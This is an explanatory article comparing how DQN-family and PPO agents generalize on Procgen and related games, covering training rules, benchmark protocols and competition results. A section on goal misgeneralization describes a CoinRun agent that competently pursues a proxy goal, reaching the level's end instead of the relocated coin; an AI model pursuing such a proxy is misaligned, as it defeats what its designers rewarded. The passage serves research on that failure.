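# How value-based and policy-gradient agents generalize on procedurally generated games, and what this shows about their goals

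## The two kinds of agent and how generalization is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, then picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this. Video games have been a standard testing ground since Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design to play seven Atari games from raw pixels. Their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring and took the action with the highest estimate. Another large family of agents adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The usual example is proximal policy optimization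 (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

On Atari, researchers usually test an agent on the same game it trained on, from nearly the same starting screens. Procgen, a suite of games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), generates its levels by algorithm, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. DQN and its descendants have often scored lower on Procgen than PPO and its descendants. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) reports little progress on generalization among value-based methods, compared with methods that learn a policy. We need to know what the agents compute and what the scores measure before we can judge whether this gap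 is evidence of a difference in goals, such as one kind of agent learning what the game rewards and the other learning something shallower.

### Acting on learned values

The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, which in Procgen is normally one attempt at one level. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ is

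$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A small change in $\gamma$ can greatly change how much a distant reward counts. A reward of 10 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 3.7 to the present return if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 9.0 if $\gamma$ is 0.999.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two averages of the return describe how well a policy does. The state-value function is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and the action-value function is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

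$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

The best achievable action values, $Q^*$, satisfy an identity known as the Bellman equation. An action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action available next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

DQN turns this identity into a training rule. Its network, with weights $\theta$, takes in the recent screens and puts out one number per action. In the version that Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) describe in *Rainbow*, training reduces the squared difference between the network's prediction $Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ and the one-step target

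$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the weights that the program refreshes from time to time. Suppose an action brings no reward, the older copy rates the best next action at 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target is then 7.92, and if the network currently predicts 7, training moves the prediction upwards. The 8 is itself a prediction and may be wrong. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate is what researchers call bootstrapping. At the last step of an episode there is nothing left to predict, so the target is simply the reward.

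To play, the agent takes the greedy action, which is the action $a$ with the largest $Q_\theta(s,a)$. During training it also has to try actions with lower estimates, since they may turn out better than estimated. DQN does this with an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

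Two descendants of DQN matter for the Procgen comparisons. QR-DQN, from Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, predicts a set of quantiles of the return for each action, where DQN predicts only the mean, and still acts on the mean. Rainbow combines six additions to DQN:

- double Q-learning, which uses one copy of the network to pick the next action and another to rate it, and so curbs overestimates;
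- replay that favors past experience with large prediction errors;
- separate network branches for the value of the state and the advantage of each action;
- targets that include several real rewards before they bootstrap;
- a predicted distribution of returns;
- learned noise inside the network, in place of $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

### Adjusting the policy

A policy-gradient agent has a network that puts out action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The agent plays for a while, and training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. As a formula, the update follows the direction

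$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps the agent has just played, and $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage, $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$, which is how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. One common estimate takes the rewards from a stretch of real play up to step $T$, adds the predicted value of the state where the stretch ends, and subtracts the predicted value of the state where it began:

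$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t).$$

If the prediction at the start is 6, the discounted rewards along the stretch add up to 1, and the discounted prediction at the end is 7, then the advantage is 1 + 7 − 6 = 2, and the actions in between get some credit. In practice, PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation, which is a weighted average of such estimates over stretches of different lengths.

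Repeating this update many times on the same batch of play tends to wreck the policy, because the estimates describe the policy that collected the data and not the one that training has since produced. PPO's remedy is to remove the incentive for large changes. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes an average over the steps in the batch:

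$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

This $\epsilon$, often 0.2, is a clipping width and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. If an action has an advantage of 2 and an old probability of 0.4, raising its probability to 0.48 gives a ratio of 1.2 and an objective of 2.4. Raising it further, to 0.6, still gives 2.4, so the policy gains nothing by going past 0.48. If the advantage is $-2$ and the probability has risen to 0.6, the minimum is the unclipped value of $-3$, and the gradient still lowers the probability. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on a task. The average score was 0.82 with a clipping width of 0.2 and $-0.39$ with neither clipping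 nor another penalty on large changes.

PPO learns values, as DQN does, because its advantage estimate contains $V$, which it learns with a separate squared-error loss. The policy is called the actor, and the value estimate, which bootstraps, is called the critic. A DQN agent uses its values to choose actions, whereas a PPO agent uses them only in training, so deleting the critic afterwards would not change how the agent plays.

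An error in the value estimates therefore affects the two kinds of agent differently. Suppose a DQN agent reaches an unfamiliar level where jumping is worth 8.1 and standing still 7.9. An error of 0.3 in one estimate can reverse the order and make the agent stand still. The same error in a PPO critic may have made some training updates worse, but it doesn't directly affect the agent's actions after training. However, the actor and critic often share most of a network, so the value loss also shapes the features the actor uses, and errors in what the critic learns can still harm the actor through those features.

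### What else changes along with the learning rule

A researcher who swaps PPO for a DQN-family agent usually changes several other things in the same move.

| | DQN and its descendants | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Random draws from a replay memory, typically the last million steps | Fresh play by the current policy, used for a few passes |
| Bootstrapping | After one step in DQN and three in Rainbow, with a maximum over next actions | In the critic and the advantage estimates, usually over longer stretches, with no maximum |
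| Exploration | Random actions, or noise in the network | Sampling from the policy, with a bonus for spread-out probabilities |
| Choice of action | The highest-valued action | An action drawn from the learned probabilities |

DQN can reuse old data because its target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent actually took next. PPO can't reuse its data nearly as much. In the easy Procgen settings of Cobbe and colleagues, PPO collects 16,384 steps of experience by running 64 copies of the game for 256 steps each, trains on those steps three times, and then collects new ones.

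How an agent chooses its actions, the last row of the table, can matter even when two agents have learned much the same thing. Procgen games are deterministic, and the agents in that paper see only the current frame. In a maze where nothing else moves, a greedy agent that walks into a wall sees the same frame again, computes the same values and walks into the wall again. An agent that samples its actions will eventually choose a different one.

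The agents also differ in settings that aren't considered part of either algorithm. The published Procgen settings use a discount of 0.999 for PPO and 0.99 for Rainbow, so the two agents were maximizing differently defined returns. Comparisons between the families still have some value, but a difference in score alone can't show that learning values instead of a policy was the cause. Showing that requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

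### Procgen

Procgen has 16 arcade-style games. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right of the level. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in BigFish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish. Every game gives the agent a 64-by-64-pixel color image and accepts the same 15 actions, though some actions do nothing in some games. A random seed determines the level, including its layout, artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The designers kept the need for memory and clever exploration low by default, so that most of the difficulty lies in recognizing what is on the screen and reacting to it.

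Cobbe and colleagues recommend two protocols for measuring generalization. On the easy setting, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. On the hard setting, it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes roughly eight times the computing power. Both protocols then test the agent on the full distribution of levels. Easy and hard describe each distribution as a whole, and individual levels within it vary a lot in difficulty. The agent spends an average of 125,000 steps on each training level in the easy protocol and 400,000 in the hard one, so it has ample opportunity to memorize them.

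Agents do memorize their training levels. PPO agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap between training and test scores closed. In another experiment, the same researchers trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as Atari does. In most games the agents became competent over the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

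The paper also has a protocol for sample efficiency, meaning how fast an agent learns, in which both training and testing use the full distribution of levels. Such results show how quickly an agent learns to cope with endless variety, but they are easy to misquote as evidence of transfer from a limited set of levels.

Raw scores differ in scale from game to game, so researchers rescale them:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

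For CoinRun the constants are 5 and 10, so a raw score of 8 becomes 0.6. For BigFish on the easy setting they are 1 and 40, so a raw score of 8 becomes 0.18. In most games, $R_{\max}$ is the highest obtainable score or an estimate of it. In StarPilot and FruitBot, where the highest score is not obvious, $R_{\max}$ is the score PPO reached after 8 billion training steps, so the top of the scale on those two games comes from one of the families being compared. The designers judged those PPO policies very close to optimal, which suggests that the bias is small.

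$R_{\min}$ comes from a policy trained with its observations masked. A normalized score of 0 therefore means that an agent does no better than one that cannot see the game, and scores below 0 are possible. In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is about 5. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, so the masked policy reaches it in about half of all levels, presumably by heading right and jumping. This means an agent can earn much of CoinRun's reward even if it cannot recognize a coin.

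Cobbe and colleagues average the normalized scores over the games to get a single number for the whole suite. Jiang and colleagues also report the median and the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results), which are less sensitive to extreme results. An agent's ranking can depend on which of these measures is used.

### Test return and the generalization gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) formalize this setting as a contextual Markov decision process in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single task, and consists of a set of states and actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a rule for rewards. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of such tasks, each identified by a context $c$. The environment draws $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of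 each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. Each Procgen game is one such family, the context is the level's seed, and the agent never receives the seed. Under the easy protocol, $p(c)$ is uniform over 200 seeds in training and over all seeds in testing. Some authors use the similar term "contextual decision process" differently. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), for example, the context is the observation itself and changes at every step.

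Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ over levels from the set $C$. The training return is $R(\pi, C_{\text{train}})$, the test return is $R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$, and the generalization gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

The full distribution technically includes the training levels. With a near-endless supply of seeds, a few hundred familiar ones make no practical difference.

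A small gap between training and test performance sometimes, but not always, means an agent generalizes well. In an imaginary game, an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 0 for failing, and one that presses buttons at random finishes 30% of levels. Agent A finishes 95% of its training levels and 70% of the test levels, while agent B finishes 50% of its training levels and 48% of the test levels.

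| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A | 9.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The random agent has the best gap of the three but is useless. It presses buttons without regard to the level, so any difference between its scores on familiar and new levels comes from a little luck in which levels ended up in the training set. Agent B's gap may be only 0.2 because what it learned carried over almost perfectly, or because it learned so little that it had hardly anything to lose on new levels. We can't tell which from the gap alone. Cobbe and colleagues note that this happens in real results, where some Procgen games have a small gap only because training and test scores are both poor.

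Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test return first, but they still see a use for the gap. It can break ties between agents with similar test returns, and someone who needs assurance that performance in use will stay close to performance in training might reasonably prefer B to A. Jiang and colleagues go further and define better generalization as a higher test return after the same number of steps on the training levels. This is a sensible goal for an algorithm, but by this definition an agent can "generalize worse" just by learning slowly, even if it has no trouble transferring what it has learned. Test return equals training return minus the gap, so when a value-based agent has a low test return, we need to check both its training return and its gap.

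### Failing, or succeeding at the wrong thing

Quite different behavior can produce the same return. Suppose two agents train on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the far right end, and are then tested on levels with the coin in the middle. One agent falls into a chasm on the way to the coin and scores 0. This is a capability failure, because the agent doesn't act competently in the new situation. The other agent dodges every saw and enemy, jumps past the coin, runs to the far right end and also scores 0. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization. The agent has kept its skill but applies it to something other than what earned the reward. "Get to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal, an aim that coincided with the rewarded one throughout training and differs from it only when the coin moves.

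"Goal" here describes an agent's behavior, without implying that the network wants anything. The paper's formal definition is also based on behavior, specifically whether the agent's actions look more like the pursuit of some reward than like an unoptimized policy.

The distinction matters because fixing one kind of failure may not help with the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its world and a separate learned model of reward. A more accurate world model should make the agent's plans more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will become better at achieving the wrong outcome.

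Standard Procgen scores don't show which goal an agent has learned. The same generator produces the training and test levels, and in CoinRun it always puts the coin at the far right. An agent that heads for the coin and an equally skilled agent that heads for the right-hand end will earn the same training and test returns, and so have the same generalization gap. Researchers have to move the coin to tell them apart, which is not part of the standard protocol.

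## The first comparisons: Rainbow against PPO

When Cobbe and colleagues released Procgen in late 2019, they included the first results for a value-based agent on the suite, comparing Rainbow with PPO on all 16 games. PPO performed much more consistently. Rainbow did clearly better than PPO in several games and poorly in some others.

The researchers gave both agents the same convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, and trained them for 200 million steps per game on the hard setting, using three random seeds. At first, Rainbow learned almost nothing with its default settings. The researchers suspected that the variety of levels was to blame. Rainbow adjusts its weights using batches of remembered steps, and if those steps come from very different levels, successive batches may push the weights in different directions. So they ran eight copies of the training program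 in parallel, each with 64 copies of the game, and averaged the adjustments. If the errors in the eight adjustments are independent, averaging cuts their variance by a factor of eight and the typical error by a factor of about 2.8.

Rainbow's scores improved greatly, which fits the suspicion about varied levels. But the paper gives no measurements of the variance, and it reports that the instability still holding Rainbow back in some games could not be diagnosed.

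The two agents also had different advantages. Besides using a different discount, PPO trained on rescaled rewards and Rainbow on raw ones. The researchers had tuned PPO for Procgen, while for Rainbow they started from the default settings and fixed what went wrong. They also set the difficulty of the games so that baseline agents would make significant progress in 200 million steps. PPO is the paper's default agent, so they would presumably have changed or left out any game in which it made no progress.

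The biggest limitation for our purposes is that the researchers followed the sample-efficiency protocol, so both agents trained and were tested on the full distribution of levels. Even if every episode lasted 1,000 steps, an agent would see 200,000 levels in 200 million steps, far more than the 10,000 that were enough to close PPO's generalization gap. An agent still has to apply what it learned on past levels to new ones, but it never has to learn from a limited set. A low score for Rainbow here means it learned too slowly or too unstably. It doesn't show whether Rainbow would have transferred what it learned from 500 levels as well as PPO, or much worse.

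### Sonic: new levels, with practice

Two earlier comparisons of Rainbow and PPO held some levels back for testing. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. Human designers made these levels, so there are far fewer than an algorithm could generate. Most objects and textures in the test levels also appear in the training levels, but in different layouts. An agent earns points for moving right, up to 9,000 by the end of a level, and up to 1,000 more for getting there quickly.

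The agent may practice on each test level for a million steps, and its score is the average over all of that practice. An agent can therefore do well because its earlier training carried over, or because it learns quickly on the test level. To see how much earlier training helped, the researchers ran each algorithm on the test levels both from scratch and after joint training, in which a single network learned all 47 training levels.

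| Agent | Training levels | Test levels, average over practice | Test levels, end of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | – | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| Rainbow from scratch | – | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| PPO after joint training | 5,084 | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow after joint training | 3,152 | 2,969 | 3,704 |

Trained from scratch, Rainbow scored almost twice as much as PPO. PPO also scored lower than a simple script, which reached 1,904 by running right, jumping at random and replaying its best attempts, without using any input from the screen. After joint training, PPO scored far higher than Rainbow on the training levels but only 159 points higher on the test levels, with error margins of 117 for PPO and 170 for Rainbow. PPO had the higher score on six of the 11 test levels.

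Joint training raised PPO's average test score by 110% and Rainbow's by only 8%. By the end of practice, Rainbow did no better with joint training than without it. This gap may have other causes besides how well each algorithm's learning carried over to new levels. PPO had learned much more from the training levels, so it had more to carry over. Rainbow, which can reuse its recent experience many times, was already good at learning a new level within a million steps and may have needed joint training less. The joint training also worked differently for the two algorithms. For PPO, 188 copies of the program each played one assigned level, whereas for Rainbow, 32 copies each had their own replay memory and drew a new level at the start of every episode.

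OpenAI, where the benchmark's designers worked, then held a public contest on 11 new Sonic levels. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the first- and third-place teams used variants of joint PPO and scored 4,692 and 4,430. The second-place team scored 4,446 with Rainbow and no joint training, which it had tried and found harmful. It had changed the number of real rewards in each target, added a layer to the network and updated the older copy of the weights more often. Its modified Rainbow beat OpenAI's own Rainbow trained from scratch by 948 points. OpenAI's joint PPO beat its joint Rainbow by only 227 points, so a few adjustments to Rainbow made about four times as much difference as the choice between the two algorithms.

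### Obstacle Tower: new levels, without practice

Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacle Tower*, compared the algorithms on a three-dimensional game whose levels do come from an algorithm. The player climbs a tower floor by floor, through rooms that may contain enemies, pits, locked doors and puzzles. A seed determines the layout of the tower. The agents earned 1 for completing a floor and 0.1 for smaller achievements, such as opening a door or picking up a key. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, either on a single tower or on 100 towers. The researchers then tested it on five towers it had never seen, without further practice. The scores are the average numbers of floors completed:

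| Trained on | Tested on | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tower | The same tower | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| One tower | New towers | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 towers | New towers | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 towers | New towers with unfamiliar artwork | 0.6 | 0.8 |

After training on 100 towers, Rainbow did much better than PPO on new ones. Juliani and colleagues take this as a sign that Rainbow's policy generalizes better. But Rainbow also earned more reward during training, so it may just have learned the game better. PPO had barely learned to play, and its agents did no better on new towers after training on 100 than after training on one.

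When the agents trained on a single tower, Rainbow completed 6.0 fewer floors on new towers, and PPO completed 3.8 fewer. The researchers think Rainbow had probably memorized the way to the key and the locked door. Neither algorithm performed well with unfamiliar artwork. Human players completed about 15 floors of new towers after five minutes of practice.

Juliani and colleagues suggest that Rainbow did better because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from play by a different policy, including older versions of itself. Its replay memory would then give it more varied experience. They didn't test this idea, and Doug Meng, who finished fifth in a later contest on the same game, suspected the opposite. He tried both Rainbow and PPO and could not get either past floor 7 consistently. He suspected that off-policy learning was hurting performance and chose an algorithm that uses only slightly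 outdated play, according to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*.

The large number of possible actions also contributed a lot to PPO's low score in the original comparison. Juliani and colleagues used each algorithm's default settings for Atari and let the agents choose among 54 combinations of movements. *PPO Dash* (Booth, 2019) cut these to eight. In short runs of 10 million steps, this change alone raised PPO's average from 1.21 floors to 4.49, a gain about as large as Rainbow's lead over PPO in the original test. Booth then changed the rewards, the inputs and several settings, added a memory to the network and trained for 200 million steps. The resulting agent completed 10 floors on average in the organizers' unseen towers.

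PPO variants took the top four places in the contest's final ranking. The winning agent, which had first learned to imitate human players, completed 19.4 floors. This reversal doesn't show that PPO generalizes better than Rainbow, because Rainbow never got the same help. Booth mentions a "Rainbow-Dash" only as an idea for further work.

### The 2020 Procgen competition

A year after Procgen's release, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tested entrants' algorithms on transfer from a limited set of levels. Entrants submitted code, which the organizers used to train agents on the 16 Procgen games and four new games the entrants had never seen. Each agent could train for up to 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor. It trained on 200 levels per game in the generalization track and could use any number of levels in the sample-efficiency track. The organizers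 scored the agents on 1,000 randomly drawn levels per game and took the best of three trials.

Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, give normalized scores for the ten finalists. They list the underlying algorithm for eight of them:

| Team | Algorithm | Unlimited levels | 200 levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
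| TRI | PPG | 0.768 | 0.608 | 0.16 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.670 | 0.529 | 0.14 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.639 | 0.494 | 0.14 |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.723 | 0.490 | 0.23 |
| zero | SAC | 0.643 | 0.470 | 0.17 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | PPO | 0.692 | 0.452 | 0.24 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.734 | 0.445 | 0.29 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and SAC | 0.692 | 0.369 | 0.32 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.370 | 0.200 | 0.17 |

PPG (phasic policy gradient) extends PPO by training the policy and the value estimate partly in separate phases. SAC (soft actor-critic), P3O and Reactor also learn a policy but make heavier use of replayed experience. Reactor uses several parts of Rainbow, including its predicted distribution of returns. None of the eight teams relied on DQN or Rainbow alone. The top places on generalization are uncertain because the report's text gives the first two to PPG, while its table lists a PPO team second.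 In either case, the leading entries with a known algorithm used PPO or PPG.

The last column shows roughly how much each team lost when its agents had only 200 levels to learn from. The two largest losses belong to Schapke, whose final version learned entirely from replayed experience, and to three_thirds, who also relied on replay. This is only weak evidence that replay encourages memorization, because SAC uses replay too, and the team zero lost less with it than Gamma did with PPG or Tang did with PPO. The teams also used different networks and settings, and they could submit different code on the two tracks. Success with unlimited levels was a poor guide to success with 200. Schapke fell from second to eighth, while MSRL rose from seventh to second. The original comparison of Rainbow and PPO on Procgen used unlimited levels, so its ranking might also have changed with a limited set.

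DQN's absence from the finalists doesn't show how well it generalizes, because the competition's two-hour limit may have excluded it for being slow to compute. In *NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition*, Blake Wulfe, who built TRI's entry with Adrien Gaidon, describes trying DQN, Rainbow and SAC. He got DQN to work in some games, but training was very slow. He thinks that off-policy methods could have done better with the same 8 million steps if there had been no time limit, because they learn more from each step by training on it repeatedly, which takes computing time.

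PPO was also easier to start with. The organizers supplied a PPO baseline, and Wulfe notes that PPO is less sensitive to its settings than DQN. He checked new code for errors by training an agent on one easy CoinRun level for about five minutes and seeing whether it learned to move right. This worked for PPO, but DQN learns so slowly at first that a correct program could fail the check. Practical differences like these affect which algorithms people develop further. *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* observes that many methods for improving generalization in procedurally generated games extend on-policy algorithms like PPO, which learn from fresh play, and that off-policy methods have received less attention.

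The amount of tuning matters even more. The MSRL team kept the basic PPO algorithm but raised its score with 200 levels from the baseline's 0.200 to 0.529 by searching over settings and network sizes and adding a penalty on large weights. That gain of 0.33 is larger than the spread among the ten finalists, whose scores ranged from 0.369 to 0.608. Someone comparing the baseline PPO with a well-tuned agent of another kind could easily have mistaken the effect of tuning for a difference between the algorithms.

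The rule for choosing actions also affected scores. When Gamma's agents always took the most probable action, they sometimes got stuck in one place, as a greedy DQN agent can. Sampling from the learned probabilities made them die too often from random mistakes in unfamiliar levels. The team instead sampled with the probabilities shifted towards the more likely actions, and scores improved in every game.

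### What the held-out levels establish

In both comparisons with held-out levels, the algorithm that did better in training also did better on the new levels. This was PPO after joint training on Sonic and Rainbow after training on 100 towers. The difference in training performance could explain both results without any difference in transfer. Obstacle Tower is the closest to a direct test of transfer, because its levels are generated and the agents could not practice on the new ones. Rainbow did better there, but this is a single game with default settings, and PPO had learned almost nothing that could transfer.

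These early results therefore support the claim that Rainbow with its default settings has trouble learning from Procgen's variety of levels, but they give little evidence for the broader idea that value-based agents transfer worse than policy-gradient agents. To test transfer, researchers would need to train both kinds of agent on the same limited set of Procgen levels, tune them with similar effort, and report training and test returns for each game.

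The results are even weaker evidence about goals. Sonic rewards moving right, so an agent that heads right regardless of what it sees is pursuing the rewarded goal, though perhaps not very competently. In CoinRun, an agent that behaves the same way could be pursuing a proxy goal.

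## Which changes to DQN help on Procgen: the case for exploration

For several years, researchers added parts to DQN and kept the ones that raised Atari scores. Hessel and colleagues combined six of these additions into Rainbow, which got the best results up to that time on 57 Atari games. In *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation*, Ehrenberg and colleagues ran DQN with various additions on Procgen to check whether such gains carry over to generated levels. They found that some popular techniques that help on Atari don't help there. They took this to mean that some research had overfitted to tasks without much variety.

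One of these techniques seems to be prioritized replay, which favors past experience with large prediction errors. Jiang and colleagues left it out of their Procgen agents, saying that Ehrenberg and colleagues had found it ineffective. Yet *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) ranks it first among Rainbow's six additions by effect on performance.

It is unclear why prioritized replay fails on Procgen. One possible reason is that replaying a step with a large prediction error helps only if the network still has something to learn from it. The error may instead persist because the outcome depends on something the agent can't see, such as what lies beyond the edge of the screen. Procgen probably produces many errors of this kind, because the 200 levels often look alike on a given screen.

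The benefit of predicting a distribution of returns did carry over to Procgen. According to Jiang and colleagues, QR-DQN, which makes this kind of prediction, was the best value-based agent there before their work. They set out to improve it by changing how it explores.

### A grid with a new starting square

Jiang and colleagues suspected that value-based agents do badly on new levels partly because they explore their training levels poorly. They first tested the idea in a game so small that it needs no neural network. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid. In training, it always starts in the same corner, four moves from the goal. In testing, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, every other move gives −0.04, and the episode stops after 250 moves if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The best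 possible total is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in testing. An agent that moves back and forth between two squares until the episode stops gets −10.

The agents keep their estimates in a table of 100 entries, one for each combination of square and move. Without a network, they can't generalize from familiar squares to unfamiliar ones. An agent can therefore do well from the new corner only if it tried the squares around that corner in training, even though it didn't need them to solve the training task.

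Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring with Q-learning, the table version of DQN's learning rule. The first is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule. The second, called UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus for moves that the agent has rarely tried in that square:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken move $a$ in square $s$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. After 10,000 steps and with $c = 1$, a move that the agent has tried four times gets a bonus of about 1.5, and one it has tried 400 times gets about 0.15.

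In an appendix, the researchers added two more methods, a simple policy gradient and Sarsa($\lambda$). Sarsa($\lambda$) learns action values and explores with random actions, as $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learning does, but it passes each reward back along the whole path that led to it. For each method, they tried ten settings of the exploration parameter, trained 100 agents per setting for 1,000 episodes each, and reported the setting with the best test return. In testing, the agents always took their top-rated action.

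| Method | Learns | Explores by | Learns from | Rank from the new corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with UCB | Action values | Bonus for rarely tried moves | Single steps | 1 |
| Sarsa($\lambda$) | Action values | Random moves | Whole paths | 2 |
| Policy gradient | Action probabilities | Sampling from them | Whole paths | 3 |
| Q-learning with $\epsilon$-greedy | Action values | Random moves | Single steps | 4 |

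The Q-learning agents quickly learned the best route from the old corner with either way of exploring. From the new corner, those trained with UCB still reliably found the best route, while those trained with $\epsilon$-greedy did worst and varied the most. The best settings were extreme. The best $\epsilon$ was 0.9, so nine moves in ten were random. The best $c$ was 45, which makes the bonus larger than the reward for reaching the goal even for moves the agent has tried 2,000 times. An agent with that setting spreads its moves evenly over the grid during training. Results were similar on a second grid, where the starting square stayed the same but in testing a gust of wind blew the agent off course with a probability of 40%.

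Value-based methods took first, second and last place, so whether an agent learns values or a policy can't fully explain how well it copes with a new start. Sarsa($\lambda$) is especially informative because it uses the same kind of value table and random exploration as Q-learning, which came last. Jiang and colleagues think Sarsa($\lambda$) does better because it learns from whole paths. When Q-learning first reaches the goal, only the value of the final move goes up. The move before it gains value only when the agent passes that way again, so the reward takes at least eight such passes to reach the far corner. Sarsa($\lambda$) can raise the value of every move on the path after one successful trip. But unlike Q-learning, it also learns the value of its own behavior, including random moves, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of learning from whole paths.

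This result complicates the case for exploration. PPO usually learns from longer stretches of play than DQN does, and the grid results suggest that this difference, as well as exploration, might explain why DQN lags behind PPO on Procgen. The UCB agent still beat Sarsa($\lambda$), and Jiang and colleagues think that exploration and learning from longer stretches may have separate benefits.

They also have a theoretical argument for exploration. It uses a known bound on how many steps Q-learning needs before every entry in the table is accurate to within some error $\delta$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

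$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\,\delta^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of its time that the agent spends on the square and move it visits least, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long its position continues to depend on where it started. If the agent visits the rarest combination half as often, the bound doubles. Entries near the training start become accurate sooner because the agent returns there at the beginning of every episode. An agent can therefore play perfectly from one corner and be lost in another.

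### From the grid to Procgen

The grid is an imperfect model of Procgen because its agent could have walked to the test corner during training, whereas exploring one Procgen level never leads into another. Jiang and colleagues reply that an agent on a new level often gets into awkward situations that good players rarely meet in training. An agent that explored more widely is more likely to have been in a similar situation before and to know how to get out of it.

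The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of BigFish. In the training level, the player can eat a small fish by swimming up. A longer route, down and to the right, leads to another small fish. An agent that explores little will find the first fish and keep swimming up. In the test level, a big fish waits above, and swimming up is fatal. But after one move, the agent can reach a position that also occurs on the longer training route. If it has practiced that route, it can turn right and eat the small fish.

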